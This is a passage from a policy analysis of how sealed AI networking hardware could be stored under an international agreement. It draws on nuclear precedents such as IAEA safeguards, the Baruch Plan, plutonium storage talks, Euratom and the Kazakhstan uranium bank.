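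The discovery of Iraq's wider secret programme in 1991 raised doubts about whether IAEA safeguards were adequate and prompted steps to strengthen them, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the agency at a distance when all was well and give it a larger role when things went wrong. If AI follows the same pattern, the first agreement may have weaker inspections than its members later wish they had.

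### Stores that nobody reopened

North Korea, Iran and Iraq are well known because something went wrong there, so judging by them alone would overstate how often seals fail. Other holdings have caused no such trouble, including the American uranium at Oak Ridge, which the government was free to withdraw. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and has kept highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards since the early 1990s. Even North Korea left the Yongbyon freeze in place for eight years.

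IAEA findings for 2003 give a rough base rate. The agency reported on 98 states that had full safeguards agreements but had not accepted its stronger inspection rules, and it found no sign that any of them had diverted material under safeguards. It found Iran and Libya in breach that year, but for undeclared activities. Secret cheating may therefore be more common than open seal-breaking.

These examples make the record look better, though probably by less than one would expect from the number 98. Many of those states had little nuclear material and no wish for a bomb. A clean report is also weaker evidence than it seems, since Iraq's fuel passed its inspection while the plan to divert it was under way. The United States had far more weapons material than it had submitted, and South Africa had chosen to disarm. The undisturbed stores therefore mostly held things that their owners had little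 reason to want back. The United States and China might badly want their best networking gear back, particularly if either suspected the other of cheating, and in that respect they would be closer to North Korea in 2002.

### Acting on a warning

Detection could be more useful under an AI agreement than in these cases, because each side would have sealed hardware of its own to take back. When North Korea opened its store, the other governments could protest, negotiate, impose sanctions or attack, but they had no sealed equipment whose return would cancel North Korea's gain. If China reopened a store of switches, the United States could reopen its own without waiting for a Security Council vote, and vice versa.

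That threat weakens the longer a state takes to carry it out. If the two sides are evenly matched, a state that responds on the day the seal breaks finishes at about the same time as the cheat, but one that first spends three months on letters and meetings finishes three months behind. The Security Council took roughly that long to express concern about North Korea. Reopening both stores would also end the pause the agreement was meant to secure, so each government would have some reason to hesitate before responding.

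The parties could settle part of this in advance. They might agree, for example, that if a seal on one side's hardware is cut, the other side may immediately recover its own hardware, but must reseal it if the breach turns out to be a false alarm. Each side could do this easily under national custody, because its equipment is already at home. If a third country or an international body held both stores, the victim of a breach would first have to persuade the custodian to release its hardware.

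## Could an international body own and hold the hardware?

The guards at a national store answer to the government most likely to want the hardware back. An international body could instead employ the guards and own the hardware. American officials considered something close to this for atomic energy in 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb. Their plan is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, headed the committee, and David Lilienthal chaired the five consultants who did most of the work.

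### The Atomic Development Authority

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues did not believe that inspectors could enforce a ban on atomic weapons while states ran their own plants. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would control the world's uranium and thorium and operate every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Countries could still run research reactors, and later some power reactors, on fuel leased from the Authority. The fuel would be denatured, or mixed with a material that made it unsuitable for a bomb unless a complex plant removed that material.

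International ownership would also make cheating easier to recognise. If states may run enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to work out what each plant is for, whereas if only the Authority may run them, any other plant is a violation whatever its purpose. An AI agreement could similarly let only the custodian possess switches above a certain speed, so that inspectors would not need to establish why anyone else had one. This limit would be harder to set than one for enriched uranium because ordinary data centres also use fast switches.

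The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and they wanted the Authority to do its own research so that it would notice. They also thought research would attract better staff than police work. A body that only guarded sealed hardware would have little interesting work to offer, but it would still need engineers who could tell current equipment from obsolete equipment.

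Barnard and colleagues proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one state seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. They did not expect guards to stop such a seizure, and wrote that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". The seizure would clearly warn other states and would give no state a decisive share. According to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the state would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war.

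That estimate assumed small stockpiles, and the consultants also wanted as much of the material as possible to be denatured or too dilute for bombs. After questions from the public, Manhattan Project scientists reviewed how much safety denaturing provided. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued that April, cautioned that it would be unwise to count on denaturing for a delay of as much as a year.

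For AI hardware, the interval would probably be shorter. In the earlier illustration, retrieval and training together took six months, but a host with the store next to its data centres might need much less. Balance would also be harder, because a switch is useful only to a state with accelerators to connect. Suppose one state has enough accelerators for six large clusters and its rival has enough for two. If each hosts switches for four clusters and both seize them, the first state gets four working clusters and the second gets two. If each hosts switches for only two clusters, each gets two, but the remaining switches have to be stored elsewhere.

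### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch kept the Authority but wanted violators to face "immediate and certain" penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

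Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons first and discuss how to check compliance afterwards, the reverse of Baruch's order. He also refused to give up the veto, which was the Soviet Union's main protection at the United Nations because it expected to lose most votes there. Soviet delegates later complained that the United States would dominate the control agency through its reliable majority.

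The American timetable also favoured the United States. The Authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants, and only later work on explosives. Acheson's committee left open when the United States would stop making bombs. To Soviet leaders, this looked like giving up their chance at the bomb while the Americans kept theirs for some years.

The UN's atomic energy commission adopted its report at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report included the ban on vetoes over punishment, according to Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands supported Baruch but let it be known that they disliked American inflexibility, according to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*. By early 1947 the plan had effectively failed.

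A compromise on the veto might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, and a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference. The Department of Energy historians found no sign that the Soviet government ever meant to negotiate seriously. The plan's failure is therefore poor evidence about states that have already agreed to stop, though it is better evidence about timing. The United States and China both have large clusters now, so they could at least hand over networking gear on the same day. The United States and the Soviet Union could not have made a simultaneous handover because only one side had anything to hand over.

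### The IAEA's unused power to hold plutonium

A small part of the 1946 idea survived in the Statute of the IAEA, which governments approved in 1956. Article XII.A.5 covers plutonium and similar material recovered from used reactor fuel. A state may keep what it needs for research and for reactors that exist or are under construction, under continuing safeguards. The agency can require the state to deposit the rest with it, but must return material promptly if the state later requests it for one of those uses. Other provisions tell the agency to spread its stores so that no country or region accumulates a large amount, according to the IAEA's 1977 article *International Plutonium Management*.

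The article's opening words, which Kupp (1983) quotes in *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage*, limit the power to the agency's own projects and to cases where the parties have asked for safeguards. Carlson, Spector and Pomper (2018) say in *The Other Fissile Material* that no member state has ever tried to activate the power. Fischer observes that by 1958 the political climate had already made some of the agency's main statutory tasks impracticable.

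The test for releasing sealed networking gear would have to differ from the one for plutonium. A state can ask for its plutonium back to use as fuel, which is lawful, but the most obvious reason to ask for the switches back is large-scale training, which the agreement forbids. Under a clause that promised prompt return for permitted uses, either the gear would stay in storage indefinitely or the owner would be tempted to invent a permitted use.

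### The plutonium storage talks of 1978 to 1982

India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a supposedly peaceful research programme, and several other countries were trying to buy reprocessing plants. Ordinary safeguards account for plutonium but do not stop a state from stockpiling it. Carlson and colleagues point out that a state with a stockpile could seize it and build weapons within months, or by some estimates weeks if it had prepared, so even immediate detection might come too late.

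The IAEA's director general set up a small working group in June 1976 to study what international management of plutonium would involve. The next year the group tentatively favoured a system that treated all states alike, could apply everywhere and would regulate the release of plutonium for domestic use as well as export. The IAEA staff thought the agency could probably afford a store but was unlikely to build one from its own budget. They suggested that the countries that produced, used and supplied the material should design the system together.

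An expert group began work on international plutonium storage in December 1978. Most countries with advanced nuclear programmes sent representatives (Turrentine, 1983, *International Plutonium Storage*). In March 1982 a minister told Parliament that Britain had taken a full part, and described the proposals as an extension of existing safeguards (Hansard, 1982). He did not expect Britain to store any plutonium except what came from reprocessing in Britain. Even a willing participant, then, seems to have had in mind international control of a store it would have had anyway.

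The experts spent three years developing a single concept, which later became Alternative A. In early 1982 a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive scheme, Alternative B. Three other countries responded with Alternative C, which was stricter than A (de Montmollin, 1983, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*).

A plutonium store can be strict or lenient about what counts as surplus and about what the owner has to show to get its material back. The Statute leaves room for argument about both. A state that decides for itself how much it needs, and can withdraw the rest on request, has given up very little, though its request gives other countries some warning. If the custodian may judge whether the need is genuine, the state has given up control of part of its energy policy. A stricter test protects better against a rush to build weapons, but it also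 makes withdrawal more like a licence that other countries can refuse.

Developing countries had reasons to fear such a licence. Since 1980 another IAEA committee had been arguing over nuclear exports, with the main suppliers pressing for tight controls and many importers wanting as few as possible. Fischer describes lingering resentment of a 1978 American law that led the United States to demand changes to existing supply contracts. Switzerland, a rich country, was also struggling to get American consent to reprocess fuel that had come from the United States. Countries that had watched these disputes could expect political conditions on withdrawals from an international store.

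The experts finished in October 1982, according to the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1982* (1983). They sent all three alternatives to the agency's Board of Governors without recommending any. Some of them had broken ranks, as Turrentine puts it, so they no longer had a common proposal, and a recommendation would have meant choosing between blocs. The Board did not approve the director general's request to let the study continue. Carlson and colleagues explain that the states with civil plutonium programmes saw no need for multilateral involvement. The store would have held these states' plutonium, so the scheme could not proceed without them.

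Nine states later agreed on voluntary guidelines, published in 1998, under which they declare their civil plutonium every year. Nobody checks whether they follow the guidelines. By the end of 2016 Britain alone was storing 133.5 tonnes of civil plutonium, enough for about 16,000 weapons by the IAEA's usual measure.

An AI agreement would start with one advantage, because governments that had agreed to seal their hardware would already see a need for some custodian. But they could hardly spend four years on the terms of release, because chips and switches would go through one or two new generations in that time and the store might open with equipment nobody wanted.

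### Euratom's title without possession

Western Europe had by then separated ownership of nuclear material from possession. The 1957 Euratom treaty created the European Atomic Energy Community, and Article 86 makes plutonium and enriched uranium the Community's property when they fall under its safeguards, which don't cover material for defence. Article 87 gives states and companies an unlimited right to use and consume whatever they have lawfully obtained, subject to the treaty's other rules. A power company therefore keeps the fuel at its own site, behind its own guards, and burns it without asking the Community's permission each time.

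Euratom also has a deposit clause similar to the IAEA's. The European Commission may require a company to place surplus material in a supervised store, and the company can have it back on request. The Commission can also withdraw material from a company as a penalty for serious breaches. These powers work inside a legal system whose members generally obey the same court, and the United States and China share no such system.

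Britain's departure from Euratom shows that an international body's ownership may count for little when a member leaves. Under the withdrawal agreement, Euratom gave up its ownership of nuclear material in Britain at the end of 2020, and title passed to the bodies already entitled to use it. The transfer was orderly and nobody seized anything, but the material stayed in Britain and its ownership changed to match its location.

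International title would still give networking gear some legal protection. A company could not lawfully sell the switches or pledge them for a loan, and the international owner could sue for any that turned up abroad. Governments would have to compensate the companies that own the gear now, another matter that the 1946 consultants left to negotiators. But title would not slow down a government that wanted to seize switches already in a warehouse it controlled.

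### A proposal to control computing power

A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) goes much further than sealing part of a cluster. The organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power, for training and for serving models, into one or a few secure sites. It would begin with existing training centres and merge them over time. AI research using more than a set amount of computation could take place only at these sites. Member states would use the resulting models for approved purposes and would regain control of more of the hardware as trust grew.

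The IOCCR would begin with a strong executive modelled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community. France, West Germany and four other countries set up that community in the early 1950s to supervise their coal and steel industries. Member states would appoint the IOCCR's leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. The organisation could cut off a member's access to advanced models or, in the worst cases, to computing power generally. Harsher penalties would require more votes.

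Stopping the organisation itself would be easier. A large enough minority of states could impose a pause against its wishes, and states would share remote off switches for the hardware. The proposal gives an illustrative threshold of about 30 per cent of members to trigger the switches, though it might be higher, even above half. The figure is low so that a majority cannot protect a dangerous project.

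The IOCCR would run its computers instead of locking them away, so the proposal has no rule for releasing sealed equipment. If states applied the 30 per cent rule to stored hardware, a minority could block its release. In a body of ten members with one vote each, three would be enough. The United States and China could each probably find two allies and block a release that favoured the other. But either could also keep its rival's hardware locked up after the agreement had broken down. An off switch would not prevent anyone from taking the hardware away, although one built into the equipment might stop it from working once someone plugged it in.

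### Votes, money and equal treatment

The main attraction of international custody is that no single government can lawfully open the store. The United States kept the right to withdraw the uranium it had placed under safeguards, and North Korea could argue that its freeze depended on a bargain the Americans had broken. A government has no comparable excuse if an international body has title, possession and release authority. It would also have to force its way past foreign guards in public view. Other states could then respond without first spending weeks debating whether it had the right to take the hardware.

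Somebody must still decide when the store may open. If release needs both American and Chinese consent, either government can keep the other's hardware locked up. A majority vote would remove that veto, but each would then have to trust countries that might side with its rival. Baruch and Gromyko's dispute was about punishment, but a vote on release would put the American and Chinese governments in a similar position.

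One episode at the IAEA suggests how much unrelated disputes can disrupt an international body. In 1981 the Board needed a two-thirds majority to appoint a new director general. Most Western delegations eventually backed a West German, and most developing countries backed a Filipino. The Soviet Union and its allies blocked both candidates in repeated ballots, until the Board settled on Hans Blix of Sweden on the last evening available. Repeated contests like that would be a serious problem for a hardware custodian that needed its director's signature to open a door.

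The following year, after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor, the agency's General Conference voted on whether to reject Israel's credentials. The first count was a tie, but the president then accepted a late vote from Madagascar, and the motion passed by one vote. Fischer recounts that the American delegation walked out and that the United States, by far the agency's largest funder, stopped taking part. It agreed to return by February 1983, after Blix wrote to the Board's members that Israel was still a full member. The plutonium experts delivered their report during the American absence, which is unlikely to have helped the report.

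A custodian that relied on the United States or China for much of its budget would be exposed to the same pressure. If the body only stored equipment, its budget would be small enough for the parties to pay several years in advance. That would protect the guards' wages, but it would not protect the body's authority if one of the two governments stopped recognising its decisions.

Equal treatment is a separate problem. The IAEA staff of 1977 wanted rules that applied to everyone, but rules on large AI clusters would fall mostly on American and Chinese companies. If every member had an equal vote, states with no hardware in storage would hold most of the votes on releasing it. If votes depended on how much hardware each country owned, other countries might see the body as a club for the two leaders, much as importers had come to see the nuclear suppliers. The IOCCR proposal would adjust each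 country's share of computing power toward population and need. Poorer states would probably welcome this, but the United States and China might not, since they would have to give up most of the hardware.

### The country around the warehouse

The host state's police and army would be stronger than the international body's guards wherever the hardware was stored. Barnard and colleagues accepted this in 1946 and relied on similar plants elsewhere to offset what a state would gain by seizing one. The IOCCR proposal would concentrate computing power in very few places, which makes each a more valuable target. It relies on the off switches and, in extreme cases, on missile strikes by individual states, and it would put the sites far from cities to limit the harm. Sealed hardware in crates, unlike working computers, needs no power station or cooling, so it would be cheap to disperse, and the 1946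 approach seems to suit it better.

A host could also interfere without taking the building by force. It might refuse visas to replacement guards, close the road or let a local court freeze the contents over a disputed debt. An agreement with the host can exempt the premises from local courts and searches, as the IAEA arranged with Kazakhstan for its uranium bank. These terms would help against an overzealous official or a private creditor, but they would not stop a government that had decided to take the hardware. A country with few accelerators could do little with the seized switches except sell them or bargain with them, whereas the United States or China could connect them to accelerators they already have.

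## What does the uranium bank in Kazakhstan show?

The IAEA already owns an international store, a uranium bank at Ust-Kamenogorsk in eastern Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for the fuel in most power reactors. Unlike the plutonium storage talks, which produced only rival drafts, the bank has a building, a stock and a signed agreement with its host country. A country whose supplier has cut it off can buy from the bank as a last resort, so it has less reason to build an enrichment plant. Supplying material in this way is nearly the opposite of keeping sealed hardware from its owner. The bank is therefore good evidence on how to write the contract for an international store, but poor evidence on whether such a store could refuse to return hardware to an owner who wanted it back.

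### Thirteen years from pledge to uranium

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, started the project in September 2006 by offering $50 million of the investor Warren Buffett's money if the IAEA could raise $100 million elsewhere. The United States promised just under $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it in July 2011. The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the host-state agreement in August 2015, and the uranium arrived in October and December 2019. The original plan was to open the bank by the end of 2014, according to Rauf (2015), who coordinated the project at the IAEA until 2012.

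Construction took up little of that time. The IAEA signed a contract with the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which runs the store, in 2016, and the building opened in August 2017. Buying and delivering the uranium took another two years. Negotiating the host-state agreement had taken almost three and a half years, which Rauf blames on both sides' inexperience and the IAEA's demands. An AI agreement could start from the existing text and should go faster, but even half the delay would be long for hardware that becomes outdated as quickly as networking gear.

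According to the IAEA, donors gave about $150 million, enough to set up the bank and run it for at least ten years without drawing on the agency's regular budget. A walkout like the American one of 1982 would not leave the bank without money. But Rauf complains that neither the board nor the donors supervised the spending properly, and that IAEA staff deflected questions by citing procurement confidentiality. Paying in advance protects a custodian if its funders withdraw, but it may also give them less control over its work.

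### Who owns the uranium and who guards it

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016) contains the text of the host-state agreement. The IAEA owns the uranium and has legal control of it. The Ulba plant owns and manages the warehouse, which covers 880 square metres, according to World Nuclear News. The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage, while Kazakhstan pays for electricity, heating and staff and is responsible for safety and security. If the plant closes or cannot do its job, the government must make sure the plant's duties are still carried out.

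Kazakh law applies at the store, but the agreement makes broad exceptions. Courts cannot seize the IAEA's property, and officials cannot search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate it, no matter who holds it. IAEA staff may enter at any time, although Kazakhstan may send an escort. They can add their own locks and seals and install equipment to watch for theft, sabotage and forcible seizure.

Kazakhs generally need the IAEA director general's consent to enter the bank. The ratified text makes exceptions for emergencies, the government's safety inspections and the plant's work under its contract, though Rauf mentions only emergencies for the plant's staff. The plant must record every such entry and report it to the IAEA. These exceptions are sensible for uranium hexafluoride, which is hazardous if it leaks, but with sealed hardware each would give people an excuse to get near the crates.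 Switches need much less looking after, so an AI agreement could probably limit unannounced entry to fires and similar emergencies.

The agreement requires Kazakhstan to provide police and other guards around the store and does not provide for IAEA guards. The IAEA owns the uranium and decides when to release it, but the uranium is on Kazakhstan's territory and, in practice, mostly in Kazakhstan's possession. International custody as defined for AI hardware would go further, because the international body would control entry to the store. The uranium bank is therefore a precedent for international ownership, locks and cameras, but not for a force that could delay a host government.

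### Disputes and withdrawal

If the IAEA and Kazakhstan cannot settle a dispute by negotiation, three arbitrators decide it. Each side chooses one, and those two choose the third. The president of the International Court of Justice can appoint a missing arbitrator, but only after six months. A side could therefore stall for six months by not naming its arbitrator, and disagreement over the third could add another six. In the earlier illustration, retrieval and training together took six months, so a state could finish a forbidden training run before the tribunal met. Arbitration would suit disputes about rent or damaged crates, but an AI agreement would need a much quicker way to decide whether a release was lawful.

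The agreement runs for ten years from 31 January 2017 and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. Neither side appears to have given notice by the first deadline, in January 2026. That May, they signed a plan for wider nuclear cooperation up to 2036, according to Interfax's *Kazakhstan, IAEA sign roadmap for long-term nuclear cooperation through 2036* (2026). Either side can also end the agreement on a year's notice if the other seriously breaches it. If Kazakhstan's breach forces the bank to leave the country, Kazakhstan pays for the move.

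A year would be ample time to move crates of switches, so a host that no longer wanted the role could leave in an orderly way. But the penalty for a host that behaved badly is small, because moving costs would be trivial compared with the value of a large store of AI hardware. A cautious owner might also want the host to put up a substantial deposit.

### Crossing Russia or China

Kazakhstan has no ocean coast. According to Rauf, the bank's nearest seaport is St Petersburg, several thousand kilometres away by rail. In June 2015 the IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia, which promised not to interfere with the cargo, restrict it or tax it. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, is responsible for getting the cargo through on time. The IAEA signed a similar agreement with China in April 2017. It also needed contracts with the carriers KTZ Express in Kazakhstan and Tenex, a Rosatom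 subsidiary, in Russia (The Diplomat (2019)). It did not sign the Tenex contract until September 2018, more than three years after the agreement with Russia.

Both deliveries of uranium to the bank depended on Russia. Orano, a French company, sent the first 32 cylinders by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan. The 7,400-kilometre journey took more than four weeks. Marta Ferrari, who ran the project for the IAEA at the time, said the delivery gave the agency confidence that it could use the same route if a country asked for uranium (IAEA). The other 28 cylinders came from Kazatomprom, a Kazakh company, by train from the Russian plant that had enriched the uranium.

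Kazakh customs rules add another wait. The IAEA must send Kazakhstan a list of goods at least 90 days before importing or exporting them, and must say how they will travel and where they will cross the border at least 30 days before. With a four-week journey, the 90-day notice brings the total to about four months. The total need not be much longer, because the IAEA could agree terms and prepare the cylinders during the notice period, but this estimate applies only if nobody tries to stop the shipment.

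American switches in the same warehouse would face a worse problem, because one of the two main rail routes crosses China, the most likely rival. China could hold up the train without touching the store, and the custody agreement would give the owner no remedy unless China had also signed a transit agreement and kept to it. The switches could go by air, since they are light and not radioactive, but the aircraft would still need permission to fly over the countries on its way. A host with a coast would therefore be better for AI hardware than one that depends on its neighbours for transit.

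The notice period is a customs formality in Kazakhstan, but it could be useful in an AI agreement. A rule requiring the custodian to announce every shipment 90 days ahead would warn the other side before any hardware left the building. It would also delay a state that needed its hardware back because its rival had already cheated, so an agreement would have to waive the notice in that case.

### Who may draw uranium

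A country that wants uranium from the bank applies to the IAEA's director general, who decides whether the country meets criteria that the board approved in advance. According to the IAEA, exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the uranium supply to a nuclear power plant, and the country must be unable to buy uranium anywhere else. The country must have a full safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's most recent safeguards report must have found no diversion of declared material. The board must not be considering any safeguards issue involving the country.

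An eligible country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The Ulba plant then prepares the cylinders, which go by train to a facility that can turn the uranium into fuel. The country may use the uranium only in a power reactor and may not enrich it further or re-export it without the IAEA's consent.

The director general must keep the board informed but does not have to wait for it to vote. A similar rule for AI hardware would help with American and Chinese vetoes, since the two governments could argue about the criteria once, before either had anything at stake. One official would then apply them. That official would still come under enormous pressure. NTI notes that countries the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran, may not regard the director general as objective even when the task is only to supply reactor fuel.

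The criterion about open safeguards issues also brings the board back into the decision. A country is ineligible while the board is considering a problem with its safeguards, even if the complaint turns out to be unjustified. If an AI agreement copied that rule, China or the United States could delay the return of the other's hardware by lodging a complaint. A safer rule would make a country ineligible only after a finding against it, and would set a deadline for reaching that finding.

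Some supplier countries wanted the IAEA to get their consent before it passed on uranium they had sold to it, which would have given them a veto of their own. The IAEA's staff refused, because a government that had cut off a country's fuel could then have blocked the emergency supply too. Rauf concludes that the agency has to buy from sellers who accept its conditions and do not insist on their own. AI hardware could raise the same problem, since American export controls can still apply to advanced chips and related equipment after the first sale. If a Chinese company sent such equipment abroad for storage, returning it might require an American licence, unless the United States had waived that requirement in the agreement.

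A smaller gap concerns transport out of Kazakhstan. Rauf says that the buyer must take ownership of the uranium at the Ulba plant, along with liability for transporting it. But the immunities in the host-state agreement protect the IAEA's property, so they might not cover uranium that the buyer already owns when it reaches the border. The supply agreement could address this for uranium. For AI hardware, the simplest solution would be to extend the custodian's immunities until the hardware reaches the owner's territory.

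None of this has been tested in practice. The Ulba plant has said that nobody had requested any uranium since the bank began operating in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This is roughly what the IAEA expected, since a 2010 memo by its staff called the bank "designed to be used rarely", as Arms Control Today's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015) reports. The bank may well have reassured buyers without supplying any of them, but with no release on record, nobody can tell how long the steps would take or whether anyone would obstruct them.

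### The Russian reserve at Angarsk

Russia set up a similar reserve much faster by keeping custody of the uranium. It stores 120 tonnes under IAEA safeguards at Angarsk in Siberia. The IAEA's board approved the arrangement in November 2009, and Russia finished stocking the store a year later, whereas the bank in Kazakhstan took nine years from approval to operation. Setting up the Angarsk store cost about $1 million, and the uranium was worth about $300 million in early 2011, according to Anton Khlopkov, a Russian nuclear policy researcher, in a chapter of Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011). Russia paid for all of it. The project needed no new enrichment plant and the president backed it, but negotiating the terms with the IAEA took almost three years.

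| | Ulba, Kazakhstan | Angarsk, Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Title | IAEA | Russia, until delivery at St Petersburg |
| Territory | Kazakhstan | Russia |
| Possession | Kazakh plant and guards, with IAEA locks and monitoring | Russian company, under IAEA inspection |
| Release authority | IAEA director general | IAEA director general |
| Disputes | Three arbitrators | Consultation only |
| Ending the agreement | One year's notice, before a ten-year term ends or after a serious breach | One year's notice at any time |

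When the director general notifies Russia that a country qualifies, Russia must issue the export licences and deliver the uranium to St Petersburg. The IAEA takes ownership there and passes the uranium on almost immediately. Neither Russia nor the IAEA's board votes on the individual request. Khlopkov calls this a key element of the guarantee, because the board might include the governments that had cut off the applicant's fuel.

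The reserve had trouble winning general support even though it took nothing away from any country. Some developing countries saw such schemes as an attempt to restrict their right to enrich uranium, and the board approved the reserve by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. Russia had by then dropped a condition that would have barred countries with enrichment plants from joining the related enrichment centre.

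In physical terms, the arrangement at Angarsk is close to national custody. Russia could refuse to load the train, and the IAEA would have no arbitrators to appeal to and no means of collecting the uranium. Russia could also lawfully end the agreement within a year. It suspended the plutonium agreement in 2016 over "unfriendly" American actions, which suggests that relations would matter more than the text of the Angarsk agreement.

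Angarsk also gives the outside body the wrong kind of power for a seal. The IAEA can order a release, and Russia has to carry it out. For sealed AI hardware, the outside body would mainly need the power to forbid a release, and a government with the switches in its own warehouse could ignore the ban. The Angarsk rule might be more useful after a breach, when a notice from a named official could settle at once, without a vote, whether the other side may open its own store.

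### How far the comparison holds

A fuel bank fails if it refuses a country that needs fuel, so its rules are designed to let fuel leave. Kazakhstan has agreed not to obstruct the movement of the IAEA's property and to complete its export procedures as quickly as possible. Sealed AI hardware must also be able to leave custody, but the greater danger is that somebody removes it too soon. A host that had promised never to obstruct a shipment could not stop one that the custodian's director had approved because of threats or bribes. An AI agreement might instead require the host to check that a release order was genuine and to refuse one that was not. This would protect the hardware better against seizure, but it would also give the host a new way to prevent its release.

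The uranium also came from willing sellers. The IAEA held an open tender, and Orano and Kazatomprom sold it the uranium and kept no claim to it. A state that handed over its networking gear would be giving up something it still wanted, probably under an agreement it distrusted. It might send its worst equipment or look for ways to get back what it sent. Buying the gear outright would settle the companies' claims, but their government would still lose the use of it, and a small international body probably couldn't pay enough to make up for that.

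No one has had much reason to raid the bank. Kazakhstan is the world's largest producer of natural uranium. Fuel for power reactors is far below weapons grade, and Kazakhstan had no enrichment plant of its own when it joined the Russian centre in 2007. Thieves would struggle to use or sell the fuel. Rauf counts about three reactor reloads in the bank, while the commercial market supplies more than 380 a year. The bank's uneventful record is therefore weak evidence about the risk to a store that one of two rival powers badly wanted to open.

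The owner of stored switches would also have more reason than a fuel buyer to resent a slow custodian, because switches lose value as newer models appear. Rauf points out that low-enriched uranium does not deteriorate and can stay in storage for many years, so a country that waits four months for it gets what it was promised.

Kazakhstan may yet face a harder test. In 2026 it was mentioned as a possible custodian for Iran's enriched uranium under a deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear*. Iran would have given up the uranium under pressure and might want it back, which is much closer to the position of a government that had surrendered its AI hardware.

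## What happened when states sent sensitive material or valuables abroad?

Governments have mostly sent nuclear material and equipment abroad for good. Iran traded away most of its enriched uranium in 2015, Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2004, and Ukraine's nuclear warheads went to Russia for dismantling. These transfers are weak evidence about storage from which someone means to retrieve the contents. A small stock of Iranian reactor fuel, which Russia agreed to send back in batches, is a closer match. Gold is too, because central banks deposit it abroad and expect to recover it. Germany brought 674 tonnes home without a dispute, but Venezuela has been trying for years to get 31 tonnes out of London.

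| Property | Host | Terms | Could it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's strategic warheads, 1994–96 | Russia | Surrendered for reactor fuel and security assurances | No |
| Libya's centrifuge equipment, 2004 | United States | Surrendered | No |
| Iran's low-enriched uranium, 2015 | Russia | Exchanged for natural uranium | No |
| Iran's unfinished reactor fuel, 2015 | Russia | Exchanged, with a right of return | Yes, up to 5 kg at a time |
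| Venezuela's gold | United Kingdom | Deposited | In principle, but not so far |
| Germany's gold | United States, France | Deposited | Yes, 674 tonnes by 2017 |

### Iran's exchange with Russia

The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Iran had to dilute the rest or sell it to a foreign buyer at the market price in exchange for natural uranium, according to NEI Magazine. On 28 December 2015 it shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia. The US secretary of state, John Kerry, said the shipment more than tripled the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, which had been two to three months (World Nuclear News, *USA applauds Iran's uranium shipment to Russia*, 2015).

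Iran's nuclear chief said Iran exchanged about 9 tonnes of enriched uranium for 137 tonnes of natural uranium from Russia. According to Heinonen's *Iran Stockpiling Uranium Far Above Current Needs* (2017), Kazakhstan supplied another 60 tonnes. Norway paid $6 million towards the Kazakh shipment and sent experts to check its transport (RFE/RL, *Norway Says Raw Uranium Shipped To Iran Under Nuclear Deal*). Heinonen points out that this was more than the uranium's market value, so other countries were in effect subsidising the handover.

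In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan, IAEA Sign Milestone Agreements for Kazakhstan to Host LEU Bank* (2015), Kazakhstan's foreign minister said the deal's annex had also named the IAEA's planned bank in Kazakhstan as a possible destination. But the bank had no building yet, and Russia could take the material at once.

This was a sale, so Iran had no right to ask for the uranium back. Russia kept its side of the bargain, and the material never returned to Iran's stockpile. But Iran still had its enrichment plant and a large supply of natural uranium, and it enriched more after the deal broke down. By June 2025 it had built up the highly enriched stockpile that inspectors can no longer locate. Sending networking gear abroad would have the same weakness if the owner could replace it.

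### The reactor fuel that Russia agreed to return

Iran also had unfinished fuel plates, containing uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent, that it eventually wanted to use in its Tehran research reactor. A few days before the large shipment, the JCPOA Joint Commission, which oversaw the deal, approved terms for sending the plates abroad and bringing them back (*Decision of the Joint Commission*, 2015).

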